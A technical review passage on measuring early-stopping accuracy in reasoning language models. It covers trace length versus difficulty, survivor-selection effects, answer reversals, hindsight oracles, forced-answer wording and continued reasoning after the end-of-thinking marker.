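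### Do hard questions draw out longer traces?

Trace length is the easiest measure of difficulty to obtain, since it needs neither forced answers nor an answer key. In *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025) compared trace length with the error rate averaged over repeated answers from several models. On MATH-500, GPQA and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, the models wrote longer responses on average to questions with higher error rates. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also found that Qwen3-8B wrote more on MATH-500 problems with higher human-assigned difficulty levels.

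For a single question, response length is a much less reliable sign of difficulty. Pu and colleagues found that the longest and shortest responses of a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 to the same question differed by an average of 3,881 tokens. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o, the rank correlation between response length and token complexity ranged from 0.08 to 0.57, depending on the prompt. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found some agreement between length and difficulty on problems similar to the training data, and none on problems with a different structure.

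Longer traces are also less often correct, partly because hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers. Suppose a model writes about 500 tokens on an easy question and is right 90% of the time, and writes about 5,000 on a hard one and is right 30% of the time. Its long traces will be right much less often than its short ones, even if length has no effect on accuracy within either question. Ballon and colleagues found that shorter traces were more accurate but could not control for difficulty. David directly observed that, as the shorter traces ended, the ones still running came increasingly from hard questions.

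Researchers remove this effect by comparing traces for the same question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) sampled 16 traces per question and subtracted the question's average from each. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. Wrong responses were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right ones for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7-billion-parameter version. Differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain these gaps.

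The gaps do not show that length causes mistakes, because a model that has gone wrong may keep checking and trying other methods, while one that has found a convincing solution stops. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found signs of this on a set of visual puzzles. Failed traces were longer than successful ones on the same puzzle, and even at equal length they had more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually".

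An early-stopping curve follows the same traces for the same question at every budget, so a change in p(b) between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens cannot be due to a difference in question difficulty.

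## Why do some curves fall as the budget grows?

A curve can fall because a model loses correct answers as it continues to reason, or because the points on the curve describe different sets of traces. The early-stopping probability p(b) counts every trace at every budget, including those that have finished. Between budgets b₁ and b₂ it changes by

Pr[wrong at b₁, right at b₂] − Pr[right at b₁, wrong at b₂],

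so it falls only if more traces lose a correct answer than gain one. Survivor accuracy, which covers only unfinished traces, can fall even if no answer changes.

### When the correct traces finish first

Suppose four traces are still running at 1,000 tokens and three of them would give a correct forced answer, so survivor accuracy is 75%. By 2,000 tokens, two of the correct traces have finished, leaving one correct trace and one wrong trace with the same forced answers as before. Survivor accuracy is now 50%, but p(b) is still 75% because it also counts the finished traces' answers.

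In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou and colleagues separate this effect from real changes in the answers. With s(R, b) again the probability of a correct forced answer from trace R, and L the length of the trace, survivor accuracy at budget b is

m(b) = E[s(R, b) | L > b].

To compare two budgets b₁ and b₂, with b₁ the smaller, take the traces that are still running at b₂ and look up how accurate they already were at b₁. That accuracy is E[s(R, b₁) | L > b₂]. Subtracting it and adding it back gives

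m(b₂) − m(b₁) = E[s(R, b₂) − s(R, b₁) | L > b₂] + (E[s(R, b₁) | L > b₂] − m(b₁)).

The within-trace term, before the plus sign, follows the same traces from one budget to the other, so it changes only if their answers change. The composition term, in the round brackets, compares two sets of traces at the same budget. If a share f of the running traces finishes between the budgets, the composition term equals

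−f × (accuracy at b₁ of the traces that finish − accuracy at b₁ of the traces that continue).

In the four-trace example, half of the traces finish. Their accuracy is 100%, compared with 50% for the others. The composition term is −25 points and the within-trace term is zero.

Real traces usually show both effects. When Zhou and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the 367 MATH-500 problems at Levels 3 to 5, 270 traces were still running at 2,048 tokens. Their percentages imply these counts of correct forced answers:

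| Traces | Number | Correct at 2,048 tokens | Correct at 2,560 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish before 2,560 tokens | 48 | 46 (96%) | |
| Still running at 2,560 tokens | 222 | 107 (48.2%) | 115 (51.8%) |
| All running at 2,048 tokens | 270 | 153 (56.7%) | |

Accuracy among the traces still running fell from 56.7% to 51.8%, although the traces that continued gained eight correct answers overall. Changes in the answers within those traces raised accuracy by 3.6 points, but the change in which traces were still running lowered it by 8.5 points.

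The next table adds up the terms over the four 512-token steps from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. All values are in percentage points. The 7B model ran only on Levels 4 and 5.

| Model | Change in survivor accuracy | Within traces | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
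| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

For five of the six models, survivor accuracy fell even though the answers in the remaining traces improved. Qwen3.5-2B is the exception because its composition term was too small to outweigh the improvement. Either few of its traces finished in this range, or the ones that finished had been only slightly more accurate than the rest.

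The +20.0 for the 7B model is the sum of the gains at each step, and each step has its own group of surviving traces, so the total does not mean that any one group improved by 20 points. For the 97 traces that lasted to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose by 2.1 points in the final step, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to +6.2.

The evidence is weaker at larger budgets. When the 1.5B model could reason for up to 16,384 tokens, survivor accuracy fell by 28.6 points from 4,096 tokens onwards. The composition term was −36.5 points and the within-trace term was +7.9, but the interval for the within-trace term ran from −4.4 to +21.8, so a small real loss among the longest traces is possible.

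Selection also affects plots made without forcing early answers. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 1.5B model's traces by length and scored only their final answers. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens. Much of this decline came from the longest group, which contained the traces that hit the 4,096-token limit. Among traces that ended on their own, the fall was only 2.4 points. Comparing problems of the same MATH level removed only about 8% of the original decline, so adjusting for difficulty labels would not have been enough to correct it.

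On multiple-choice questions, Carlon and colleagues also found that accuracy among traces still running stayed flat or moved up and down while accuracy over all traces rose. They report the share of unfinished traces with every curve because that group can become very small. In one comparison of two prompts on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, both prompts' traces were still running on 25 questions at 8,192 tokens and on one at 16,384.

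Their smaller models also showed a few slight drops in p(b) itself at large budgets. Selection cannot explain those.

### Correct answers that the model later loses

*Thinking Past the Answer* includes a question about a food web from which the gulls disappear. The model's forced answer was at first the correct one, that krill would decrease. The answer later changed to herring, even though the model had written in its reasoning that herring would increase. A separate model sorted 4,842 such changes from a right answer to a wrong one, all on questions with images, by their main cause. Most came from faulty logic or misreading the image, and calculation errors were not the largest group for any combination of model and benchmark.

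In mathematics, few traces reach a correct answer and then end with a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues counted the traces that had a correct forced answer by 2,048 tokens but a wrong final answer. For the 1.5B model, run eight times on each of the 367 problems, these made up 100 of 2,936 traces, or 3.4%. In single runs of the four models outside the R1-Distill-Qwen family, the rate was 1.9% to 3.0%. Temporary reversals are more common. In a single run of the 1.5B model, 10.9% of traces went from a correct answer to a wrong one at least once, but most of them recovered by the end.

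Ballon and colleagues compared the answers models gave when forced to answer without any reasoning with their answers after the complete trace. Answers went from right to wrong on 7% to 11% of GPQA Diamond questions, depending on the model, and on 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro questions. More answers went from wrong to right, so average accuracy still rose. Some of the lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which count as reversals if the model then reasons its way to a wrong answer.

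Zhou and colleagues selected their starting points without looking at how the traces ended. Using only traces known to have ended wrong would exaggerate the harm of continuing, because every one of them lost its correct answer. They took every trace from the 1.5B model, at all five MATH levels, that had a correct forced answer by 2,048 tokens, and returned to the first checkpoint where the forced answer was correct. This gave 379 starting points. From each one, the model continued four times, with the original limit of 4,096 tokens for the whole trace.

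The forced answer was correct at all 379 points, and 96.4% of the continuations ended correctly. Continuing therefore lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% interval: 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. At 13 points, at least two continuations lost the correct answer, and at three of those points all four did.

Much of the loss came from a few problems. Twelve of the 379 points belonged to traces that had originally ended wrong. Only 47.9% of the new continuations from these points ended correctly, compared with 98.0% from the others. In an earlier run with eight continuations per point, none ended correctly at two of the twelve points, while all eight did at two others, where the original loss seems to have been bad luck.

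The losses were also concentrated in a few problems when the model attempted every problem eight times. Ten of the 367 problems accounted for 40% of the traces in which the model lost an early correct answer. On five problems, this happened in at least five of the eight traces. The p(b) of an individual question may therefore fall substantially even if the benchmark average rises.

The model can give a correct forced answer at one of these points without having settled the question. Zhou and colleagues had also sampled 16 immediate answers at each of the twelve points. On average 80% were correct, but at two points only 38% were. In the run with eight continuations per point, 85 of the 96 continuations from these points were unfinished at the token limit, so their final answers were also forced. Some might have recovered with more time, but raising the limit did not make losses rarer in a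 new set of traces. The loss rate was 3.3% with a limit of 16,384 tokens and 2.5% when the researchers cut the same traces at 4,096.

### Why a forecast of success cannot say when to stop

Even if two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, it may be right to stop one and continue the other. Suppose an answer forced now would be correct 75% of the time in the first trace and 25% in the second. Stopping now would raise expected accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first and lower it by 25 in the second. A forecast of the final result would be 50% for both, so it couldn't be used to decide which to stop.

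The chance of ending correctly is what Bachmann and colleagues call the potential of a partial trace. Write it as φ(R, b). The accuracy gained by stopping at b is

s(R, b) − φ(R, b).

When the trace ends, s equals φ because the current answer is the final answer. Before then, φ − s is the expected remaining change in s. The current answer will probably improve if this difference is positive and get worse if it is negative.

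Following the forecast over time does not help. The average potential over all traces is the same at every budget, and a similar rule holds from any point within a single trace. An accurate forecast of 50% may move to 80% or 20% after another paragraph, but the average of its possible next values is still 50%. (A quantity with this property is called a martingale.) The average stays the same whether further reasoning is improving the current answer or damaging it, so a steady forecast is no evidence that continuing is harmless.

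Zhou and colleagues produced an extreme case by calling a correct answer an error and proposing a wrong one in the inserted remark. They tried this at 90 of the 379 points.

| | Without the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate forced answer correct | 100% | 32.2% |
| Final answer correct if the model continues | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy gained by stopping | +5.6 points | −61.4 points |

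Right after the remark, 64.4% of the forced answers were the proposed wrong one. When the model continued, only 5.0% of its final answers were that answer. Stopping went from slightly better than continuing before the remark to far worse after it. The chance of ending correctly barely moved, so tracking that forecast alone would not have revealed the change.

A remark that expressed doubt without proposing another answer had little effect. At 96 points, 91.7% of the forced answers remained correct after it. Most of the drop to 32.2% therefore came from the wrong answer in the text, not from the claim that there had been a mistake.

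### Testing whether a curve ever falls

Some drops in a measured curve are due to chance. To test whether individual traces have larger drops than chance would produce, Nguyen and colleagues cut traces at random positions and sampled eight answers at each cut. They used 30 problems from AIME 2026 and between 128 and 196 questions from each of four other benchmarks.

They then used isotonic regression to fit the best curve that never falls. Wherever a point is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no drops remain. For example, if four cuts along one trace give 2, 6, 4 and 8 correct answers out of eight, the fitted values are 2, 5, 5 and 8.

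| Cut | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Best curve that never falls | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.00 |

Nguyen and colleagues measure the size of the reversals by averaging the drop in accuracy over every pair of an earlier and a later cut, counting a rise as zero. The example has six pairs and a single drop of 0.25, so the average is 0.25 / 6 = 0.042. Even if the fitted curve were the true one, sampling eight random answers at each cut would give an average of about 0.018. The excess reversal is the difference, 0.024 or 2.4 percentage points.

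The average excess reversal across the models and benchmarks tested was 1.17 points. The highest was 3.55 points, for GPT-OSS-20B on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. These figures are averages over all pairs of cuts, so they don't measure the share of traces with a reversal. Small drops in many traces could produce the same average as large drops in a few.

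The estimates may also be slightly too high. If accuracy along a trace is constant, the fitted curve still rises somewhat because of noise. Random answers drawn from a rising curve contain fewer drops than answers drawn from a flat one, so the allowance for chance is too small.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked at traces where one stopping method had produced a correct answer, and calculated what share of the answers that other methods gave later in the same trace were wrong. The table gives the lowest and highest shares among five models.

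| Benchmark | Type of question | Later answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 1.6% to 5.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1.4% to 7.8% |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.8% to 9.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice, many subjects | 6.0% to 13.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice, science | 6.0% to 19.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 8.3% to 17.9% |
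| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice, misconceptions | 10.1% to 16.9% |
| HaluEval | Two options, factual accuracy | 3.1% to 20.6% |

The least stable benchmark varied by model. Gemma 4 E4B had its lowest rate of all eight benchmarks on HaluEval, 3.1%, while a distilled 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had its highest there, 20.6%.

The finding that continuing rarely loses a correct answer comes from mathematics problems, so these results need not contradict it. On MATH-500, the rates of 1.6% to 5.2% are close to the loss of 3.6 points from the 379 starting points. The higher rates come mostly from other kinds of questions, which Zhou and colleagues did not test. Answers on several of those benchmarks are also easier to guess, so more of the early correct answers may be lucky guesses.

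The two studies also measure different things. Zhou and colleagues compare an early answer with the final one, while Nguyen and colleagues compare answers throughout the trace. If a trace goes from right to wrong and back to right, only Nguyen and colleagues count a reversal. Both studies find that accuracy improves on average as reasoning continues but gets worse in some individual traces. A stopping method based on the assumption that accuracy never falls will therefore be wrong about some traces, although this does little harm on mathematics problems.

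### The best budget in hindsight

Researchers often use a hindsight oracle to estimate how much accuracy early stopping could add. For each trace, the oracle checks the forced answers at all budgets against the answer key and picks the smallest budget that gave a correct one. Its accuracy is the share of traces with at least one correct answer. Its gain over complete reasoning is therefore the share of traces that were right at some budget but wrong at the end.

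This calculation rewards luck. Imagine a question on which every forced answer is a coin flip, independent of the others. Any fixed budget gives an accuracy of 50%. With eight budgets, the chance that at least one answer is correct is

1 − 0.5⁸ = 0.996,

so the oracle is right 99.6% of the time, although no budget is better than any other. In general, if each answer is right with probability p, the oracle's accuracy with K independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

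| Chance that one answer is right | 1 budget | 2 budgets | 4 budgets | 8 budgets | 16 budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Forced answers from the same trace are not independent, and a model that repeats the same wrong answer gives the oracle no extra chances of a correct one. The overstatement is worst when the answers vary a lot between cuts. Sampling the answers instead of decoding them greedily adds variation, and more cuts give more chances to be right by luck.

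Published gains differ by more than a factor of ten.

| Study | Model and benchmark | Forced answers | Complete reasoning | Oracle | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | Greedy, at most 8 | 77.3% | 79.1% | 1.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | Greedy, at most 8 | 77.5% | 80.0% | 2.5 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics and science | Sampled, fixed set of budgets | 82.4% | 89.4% | 7.0 |
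| Nguyen and colleagues | R1-Qwen3-8B, mathematics and science | Sampled, fixed set of budgets | 74.9% | 85.8% | 10.9 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | R1-Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA and HaluEval | Sampled, fixed set of budgets | 54.0% | 73.0% | 19.0 |
| *Thinking Past the Answer* | Qwen3, GPQA | After every line, about 126 per trace | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1 |
| *Thinking Past the Answer* | Qwen3, AIME 2025 | After every line, about 373 per trace | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.4 |

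The two smallest gains are imprecise. The 1.5B model had 110 test traces and the 7B model had 80, so their gains of 1.8 and 2.5 points amount to two traces each. The 95% intervals run from 0 to 4.5 points and from 0 to 6.2 points. Even the upper ends are below most of the other gains in the table.

Luck probably explains part of the difference. The 19-point gain of R1-Qwen3-8B comes from TruthfulQA and HaluEval, where the model's accuracy without reasoning was 49.4%. HaluEval questions have two possible answers, so even random guessing would often give the right answer at one of several budgets. Real reversals also contribute, since correct answers were less stable on these benchmarks than on MATH-500. The oracle's accuracy does not show how much each contributes to the gain.

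*Thinking Past the Answer* argues that early correct answers are not mainly lucky guesses. Among image questions that a model answered correctly at some point, its final answer was wrong on 24% of the free-form questions and 11% of the multiple-choice ones. Random guessing should make the multiple-choice rate higher, because a correct option is easier to guess than a free-form answer.

This is good evidence against blind guessing, but a model can still be right by luck. If it is undecided between three plausible numbers, it may give the right one at some of several hundred cuts without any good reason to prefer it. The free-form questions may also have been harder, which would lead to more wrong final answers.

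The same study reports that the probability of being correct drops to about 0.2 within roughly 100 lines after the first correct answer. Measuring from the first correct answer favours lucky guesses, because any guess that happens to be right sets the starting point. Selection may also contribute, because only long traces continue for another 100 lines, and these tend to come from harder questions. Unless the calculation keeps counting finished traces, the later part of the decline describes a different group of traces from the beginning.

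An experimenter can remove the effect of luck by choosing the budget with one set of answers and scoring it with fresh answers from the same cut. On the coin-flip question, the oracle's accuracy would then fall from 99.6% to 50%. For a trace that loses a correct answer, the fresh answers would still be right at the earlier cut, so the gain would remain. Even this corrected gain is an upper limit on what a real stopping rule could achieve, because the rule must choose the budget without seeing the answer key.

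## Does the forced answer show what the model had worked out?

A forced answer usually matches what the model has worked out when it comes late in a trace, but early on it often depends on how the experimenter asks for it. This matters less to an operator, because p(b) still gives the accuracy that a particular closing text will produce. It matters more to anyone who reads the curve as a record of the model's progress, because several features of the method can raise or lower parts of the curve.

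### Replacing the reasoning with other text

Ballon and colleagues tested whether forced answers use the reasoning by replacing it with other text of the same length. Random tokens, another question's reasoning and shuffled tokens from the original trace each lost most or all of the gain that the original gave, so forced answers do use the reasoning. Shuffled text did best of the three, perhaps because it still contains every mention of the option that the model came to favour.

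Carlon and colleagues ran the same controls with fixed token budgets. Replacing the original reasoning with another question's lowered accuracy by an average of 17.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 for GPT-OSS-20B across the budgets. Random and shuffled tokens lowered it less. Coherent reasoning about the wrong question can steer the model towards a particular option, which random tokens don't do.

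Forced answers also agree with natural ones when the trace is complete. In a separate validation, Carlon and colleagues found that the two matched in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, benchmark and settings. They also searched 2,788 complete GPT-OSS traces for the marker that opens the answer channel and found none, so the model could not have copied its forced answer from a final answer left in the trace by mistake.

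The model could still have copied the answer from its reasoning. In an example from Ballon and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B works out which of four exoplanets is densest, and the last line of its reasoning gives D as the final answer. After that, any sensible closing text would get the answer D. Agreement on complete traces therefore confirms that the experimenter can read an answer correctly once the model has one, but it is weak evidence about traces cut off partway through.

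The forced answer also follows the text when the text is wrong. Ballon and colleagues gave stronger models partial traces from a weaker model's wrong answers on GPQA Diamond. When the stronger models had to answer immediately, they repeated the weaker model's wrong answer 27.5% to 50.7% of the time after the first fifth of a trace, and 50.2% to 66.1% of the time after four fifths. When they could reason further before answering, the range after four fifths fell to 30.1% to 56.8%. An immediate answer therefore reflects what the text so far suggests, which may be less than the model could work out from the same point.

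### Reasoning that continues after the cut

Inserting the end-of-thinking marker does not always stop a model from reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, cut traces from four models on four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond. They chose where to cut with Dynasor and with DEER, a method that tries out an answer whenever the model writes "Wait" and stops if the model is confident in it. They counted how often the model wrote a second end-of-thinking marker in its response, as if the thinking block were still open.

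| Model | Average with DEER | Average with Dynasor | Highest rate on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% | 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

Size alone does not explain the rates, since the two 14-billion-parameter models differ by a factor of ten or more.

The text before the second marker looks like ordinary reasoning. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on AIME 2024, with cuts chosen by DEER, responses with a second marker had a median of 4,674 tokens before that marker and 463 after it. The median number of times "Wait" appeared was 22 before the marker and zero after it. Across 168 such responses on all five benchmarks, the number of tokens before the second marker correlated at 0.67 with the number of reasoning tokens that the cut had removed. In many cases, the model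 seems to have done much of the missing reasoning anyway.

A second marker was more common after earlier cuts. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rarely wrote one when the cut removed less than a fifth of the trace, but wrote one about 40% of the time when the cut removed more than nine tenths. It never wrote one after ending its reasoning by itself.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same behaviour in newer models with a broader test. They searched the responses for thinking markers and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". For Qwen3.5-4B, nearly 50% of responses after early cuts contained at least one of these, and the rate was still substantial after later cuts. For Gemma 4 E4B, the rate fell from about 20% after early cuts to almost zero after later ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no continued reasoning after any cut. Searching for words catches reasoning that has no second marker,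 but it also counts a harmless "actually" in an explanation, so the true rates may be lower.

The effect on the curve depends on how much the model may write after the cut. If it may write at length, the true budget is larger than the stated one and the measured accuracy is too high. If a share c of the traces continues for e more tokens, and these traces are otherwise typical, the measured value is

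(1 − c) p(b) + c p(b + e).

If the experimenter instead allows only a few tokens, the traces that continue contain no readable answer. Counting them as wrong gives an estimate of (1 − c) p(b), which is too low.

The climbing question from the section on difficulty has a ceiling of 0.95 and a halfway budget of 300 tokens. Suppose 40% of its traces continue for another 512 tokens after a cut at 256 tokens, and 10% do so after a cut at 1,024.

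| Budget | p(b) if the model stops at once | Measured with long answers | Measured with a short cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 1,024 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

If the forced answer can be long, the curve starts too high and rises too little, so the question looks easier at small budgets than it is. A short cap on the answer makes the whole curve too low, with the largest relative error at the start. Two laboratories that allowed different answer lengths could run the same model on the same question and report 0.57 and 0.24.

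### Why the marker does not always work

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models were paying too little attention to the inserted marker. When a model produces a token, each of its attention heads assigns weights to all the earlier tokens, and these weights add up to 1. The weights come from scores, so adding a constant α to the marker's score changes its weight from w to

w e^α / (1 − w + w e^α).

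For example, α = 2 would raise a weight of 0.02 to 0.13. Koh and colleagues added such a constant in every layer and head, but only while the model was writing its response, so the reasoning before the cut stayed the same.

Increasing attention to the inserted marker (positive α) made continued reasoning rarer and responses shorter, while decreasing it (negative α) often had the opposite effect. Increasing attention to the marker that opens the thinking block, or to tokens shortly before the cut, did not have the same effect, so attention to the inserted marker is at least part of the cause.

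The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much the extra reasoning had raised accuracy. With DEER's cuts, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had written a second marker in 178 responses. The published percentages imply these totals over the five benchmarks:

| Responses | Number | Correct before | Correct with more attention to the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a second marker | 178 | 155 (87%) | 135 (76%) |
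| Had no second marker | 1,909 | 1,640 (86%) | 1,686 (88%) |

With the added attention, only 26 of the 178 responses still had a second marker, and 20 fewer were correct. The other responses became slightly more accurate, so the change did not simply make the model worse. Most likely, the extra reasoning had produced some of the 155 correct answers, and a curve that counted those answers as reached within the stated budget would be too high.

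DEER cuts a trace only when the model is already confident in its answer. A fixed budget can cut a trace halfway through a calculation, so the gain from extra reasoning could be larger on an early-stopping curve than with DEER.

### Different wording, different answer

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested whether the answer depends on the closing text. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, AMC23 and AIME 2024 and forced two answers at every cut, one with their own request for a boxed answer and one with the wording from Dynasor. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third.

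If the model had already reached an answer, right or wrong, both wordings should usually produce it. The high rate of disagreement suggests that many early forced answers are placeholders the model gives because the closing text requires an answer.

The wording had little effect on average accuracy, which differed by 0.9 percentage points between the two closing texts over 46,360 pairs of answers. But this average covers all positions, and the gap could be larger at the start. If the first tenth of each trace supplied a tenth of the pairs, a gap of nine percentage points there and none elsewhere would also average 0.9. The result is therefore stronger evidence that wording matters little in the later part of a benchmark curve than at the first few points.

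A change in the closing text can move a trace's settling point or alter its number of answer changes while barely affecting the accuracy curve. Both measurements depend on which answer the model gives at each cut, even if all the early answers are wrong.

A placeholder can also persist across several cuts. On one MATH-500 problem with the answer 46, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave 37 at ten cuts in a row, spaced 64 tokens apart, and later reached 46. In 736 of the 1,500 MATH-500 traces that Mo and colleagues checked, several successive forced answers agreed on a result that the model later gave up, and 84.2% of those traces still ended with the correct answer. A forced answer may repeat because the text still suggests the same guess.

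Two annotators also read all 134 cases in one set of MATH-500 runs where the forced answers agreed but were wrong. They judged that the model had not yet settled on an answer in 56.7% of cases, that it had settled on the wrong answer in 24.6%, and that the error came from the output format in 18.7%. These runs used a single model and a limit of 3,072 tokens, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

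### Answers in the wrong format

A model can work out the answer and still fail to give it in the form that the experimenter reads. The exoplanet question, for example, labels the planets a to d, and its answer options are "A. d", "B. a", "C. b" and "D. c". GPT-OSS-20B first worked out that planet c was the densest and then matched it to option D. Stopping the model between those two steps could easily have produced the letter C, which is the wrong option, even though the model had already identified the right planet.

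Reading the probabilities of the option letters causes another problem when the model is likely to begin its answer with something else. Ballon and colleagues found that 27% of Qwen3-8B's traces contained LaTeX answer boxes. After such a trace, the model tended to start its answer with another box, which left little probability for the bare letters. Suppose A, B, C and D receive probabilities of 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. Their sum M is 0.01, and the readout gives A, even if the model would have written C inside the box.

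Qwen3-8B's small remaining probabilities favoured A, which explains the drop at the end of its curve. Its complete traces even appeared less accurate than those of the smaller Qwen3-4B. Boxes may have affected mainly the last point on the curve because models usually write them just before they finish reasoning.

Results from Dong and colleagues also suggest that the readout can lower the accuracy of forced answers. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its forced answers as text at the end of complete traces, they were no less accurate than its natural answers. The forced answers were correct on 75.9% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 73.9% for natural answers, and both were correct on 61.1% of GPQA Diamond questions.

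A high probability for one letter does not show that the model has worked out the answer, even when the letters together hold nearly all the probability. In experiments by Ballon and colleagues, models became more confident in both right and wrong answers as they reasoned. Before the end of the trace, confidence was higher on correct answers than on wrong ones, by 5 to 15 points on GPQA Diamond and 10 to 30 on MMLU-Pro. By the end, this gap had nearly vanished for every model except Qwen3-8B, whose figures the boxes had distorted.

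### Answers that are cut off

A cap on the length of the forced answer lowers the curve whenever a valid answer does not fit. The problem is worst in code, where answers are long. For programming tasks, Nguyen and colleagues raised the cap on the provisional answers used by stopping methods to 100 tokens, five times its usual value, but this covered only a sixth of an average program. They allowed 2,048 tokens for the final answers that they scored.

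A cap on answer length can lower some points on the curve more than others. If a model tends to explain itself or continue reasoning after an early cut, more of its answers will run past the cap at small budgets. The curve will then rise partly because the answers get shorter as the budget grows, even if they do not get better.

Dong and colleagues stop at the first line break, which would miss an answer that the model puts on its second line. Koh and colleagues take the last boxed answer in the response, so any reasoning after the cut counts towards the result. Taking the first boxed answer would not solve this, because the models often wrote a boxed answer just before the second end-of-thinking marker, after the extra reasoning.

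### Work outside the thinking block

Forced short answers can also understate the accuracy of models that reason in their response, as they did for the distilled Llama model on GSM8K. Dong and colleagues found the same behaviour in a distilled Qwen model. The table compares both kinds of answer after complete traces.

| Model and benchmark | Average reasoning tokens | Forced short answer | Natural answer | Difference in points |
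|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 153 | 66.0% | 79.0% | 13.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 189 | 83.2% | 89.2% | 6.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 2,482 | 72.4% | 77.8% | 5.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 2,767 | 88.2% | 88.6% | 0.4 |

So a curve made only of forced short answers would level off too low. The third row shows that this can happen even when the average trace is long, though that average may include some very short traces.

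In an extreme case, the thinking block is empty. AdaptThink-7B is a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained to skip the thinking block on easy questions. Its unforced answers were correct on 90.4% of the GSM8K test questions, slightly more than the original model's 89.0%. If an experimenter forced a short answer after an empty block, the model would have to solve the problem without writing out any reasoning, and the result would badly understate its ability. Dong and colleagues therefore used the models' unforced responses for this comparison.

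Forced answers can also be more accurate than natural ones. For Qwen3-8B on AQuA, forced answers after complete traces were correct 90.0% of the time, compared with 85.8% for natural answers. In 7.7% of those runs, the model was still reasoning when it reached the length limit. These runs could account for the difference, because they may never produce a natural answer but can still produce a correct forced one.

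### Can hidden states reveal the result earlier?

If the forced answer is wrong at some budget, the model may still hold information that the answer does not express. Researchers look for this information in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing each token. They train a simple classifier, called a hidden-state probe, to predict something from these numbers without asking the model for an answer.

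David trained such probes to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a MATH problem. After four reasoning tokens, the probe had an AUC of 0.84. The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct trace than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. A baseline using the length of the text so far and the model's uncertainty about the next token reached at most 0.59.

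Four tokens are too few to solve a competition problem, so the probe must mostly use information about the question. Difficulty alone goes a long way. The set contained equal numbers of easy and hard problems, so the model's success rates of 85.1% and 32.1% mean that about 73% of the correct traces came from easy problems, and 82% of the wrong ones from hard problems. A classifier that knew only whether each problem was easy or hard, and split ties evenly, would have an AUC of

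0.73 × 0.82 + ½ (0.73 × 0.18 + 0.27 × 0.82) ≈ 0.77.

The probe has some information beyond these two labels. After four tokens, its AUC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, rising to 0.84 and 0.76 after 32 tokens. But problems also differ in difficulty within each group, and the probe may partly have predicted which solutions were short enough to finish within the 512-token limit. David did not force answers at the same positions, so the experiment can't show that hidden states predict the outcome earlier than forced answers do.

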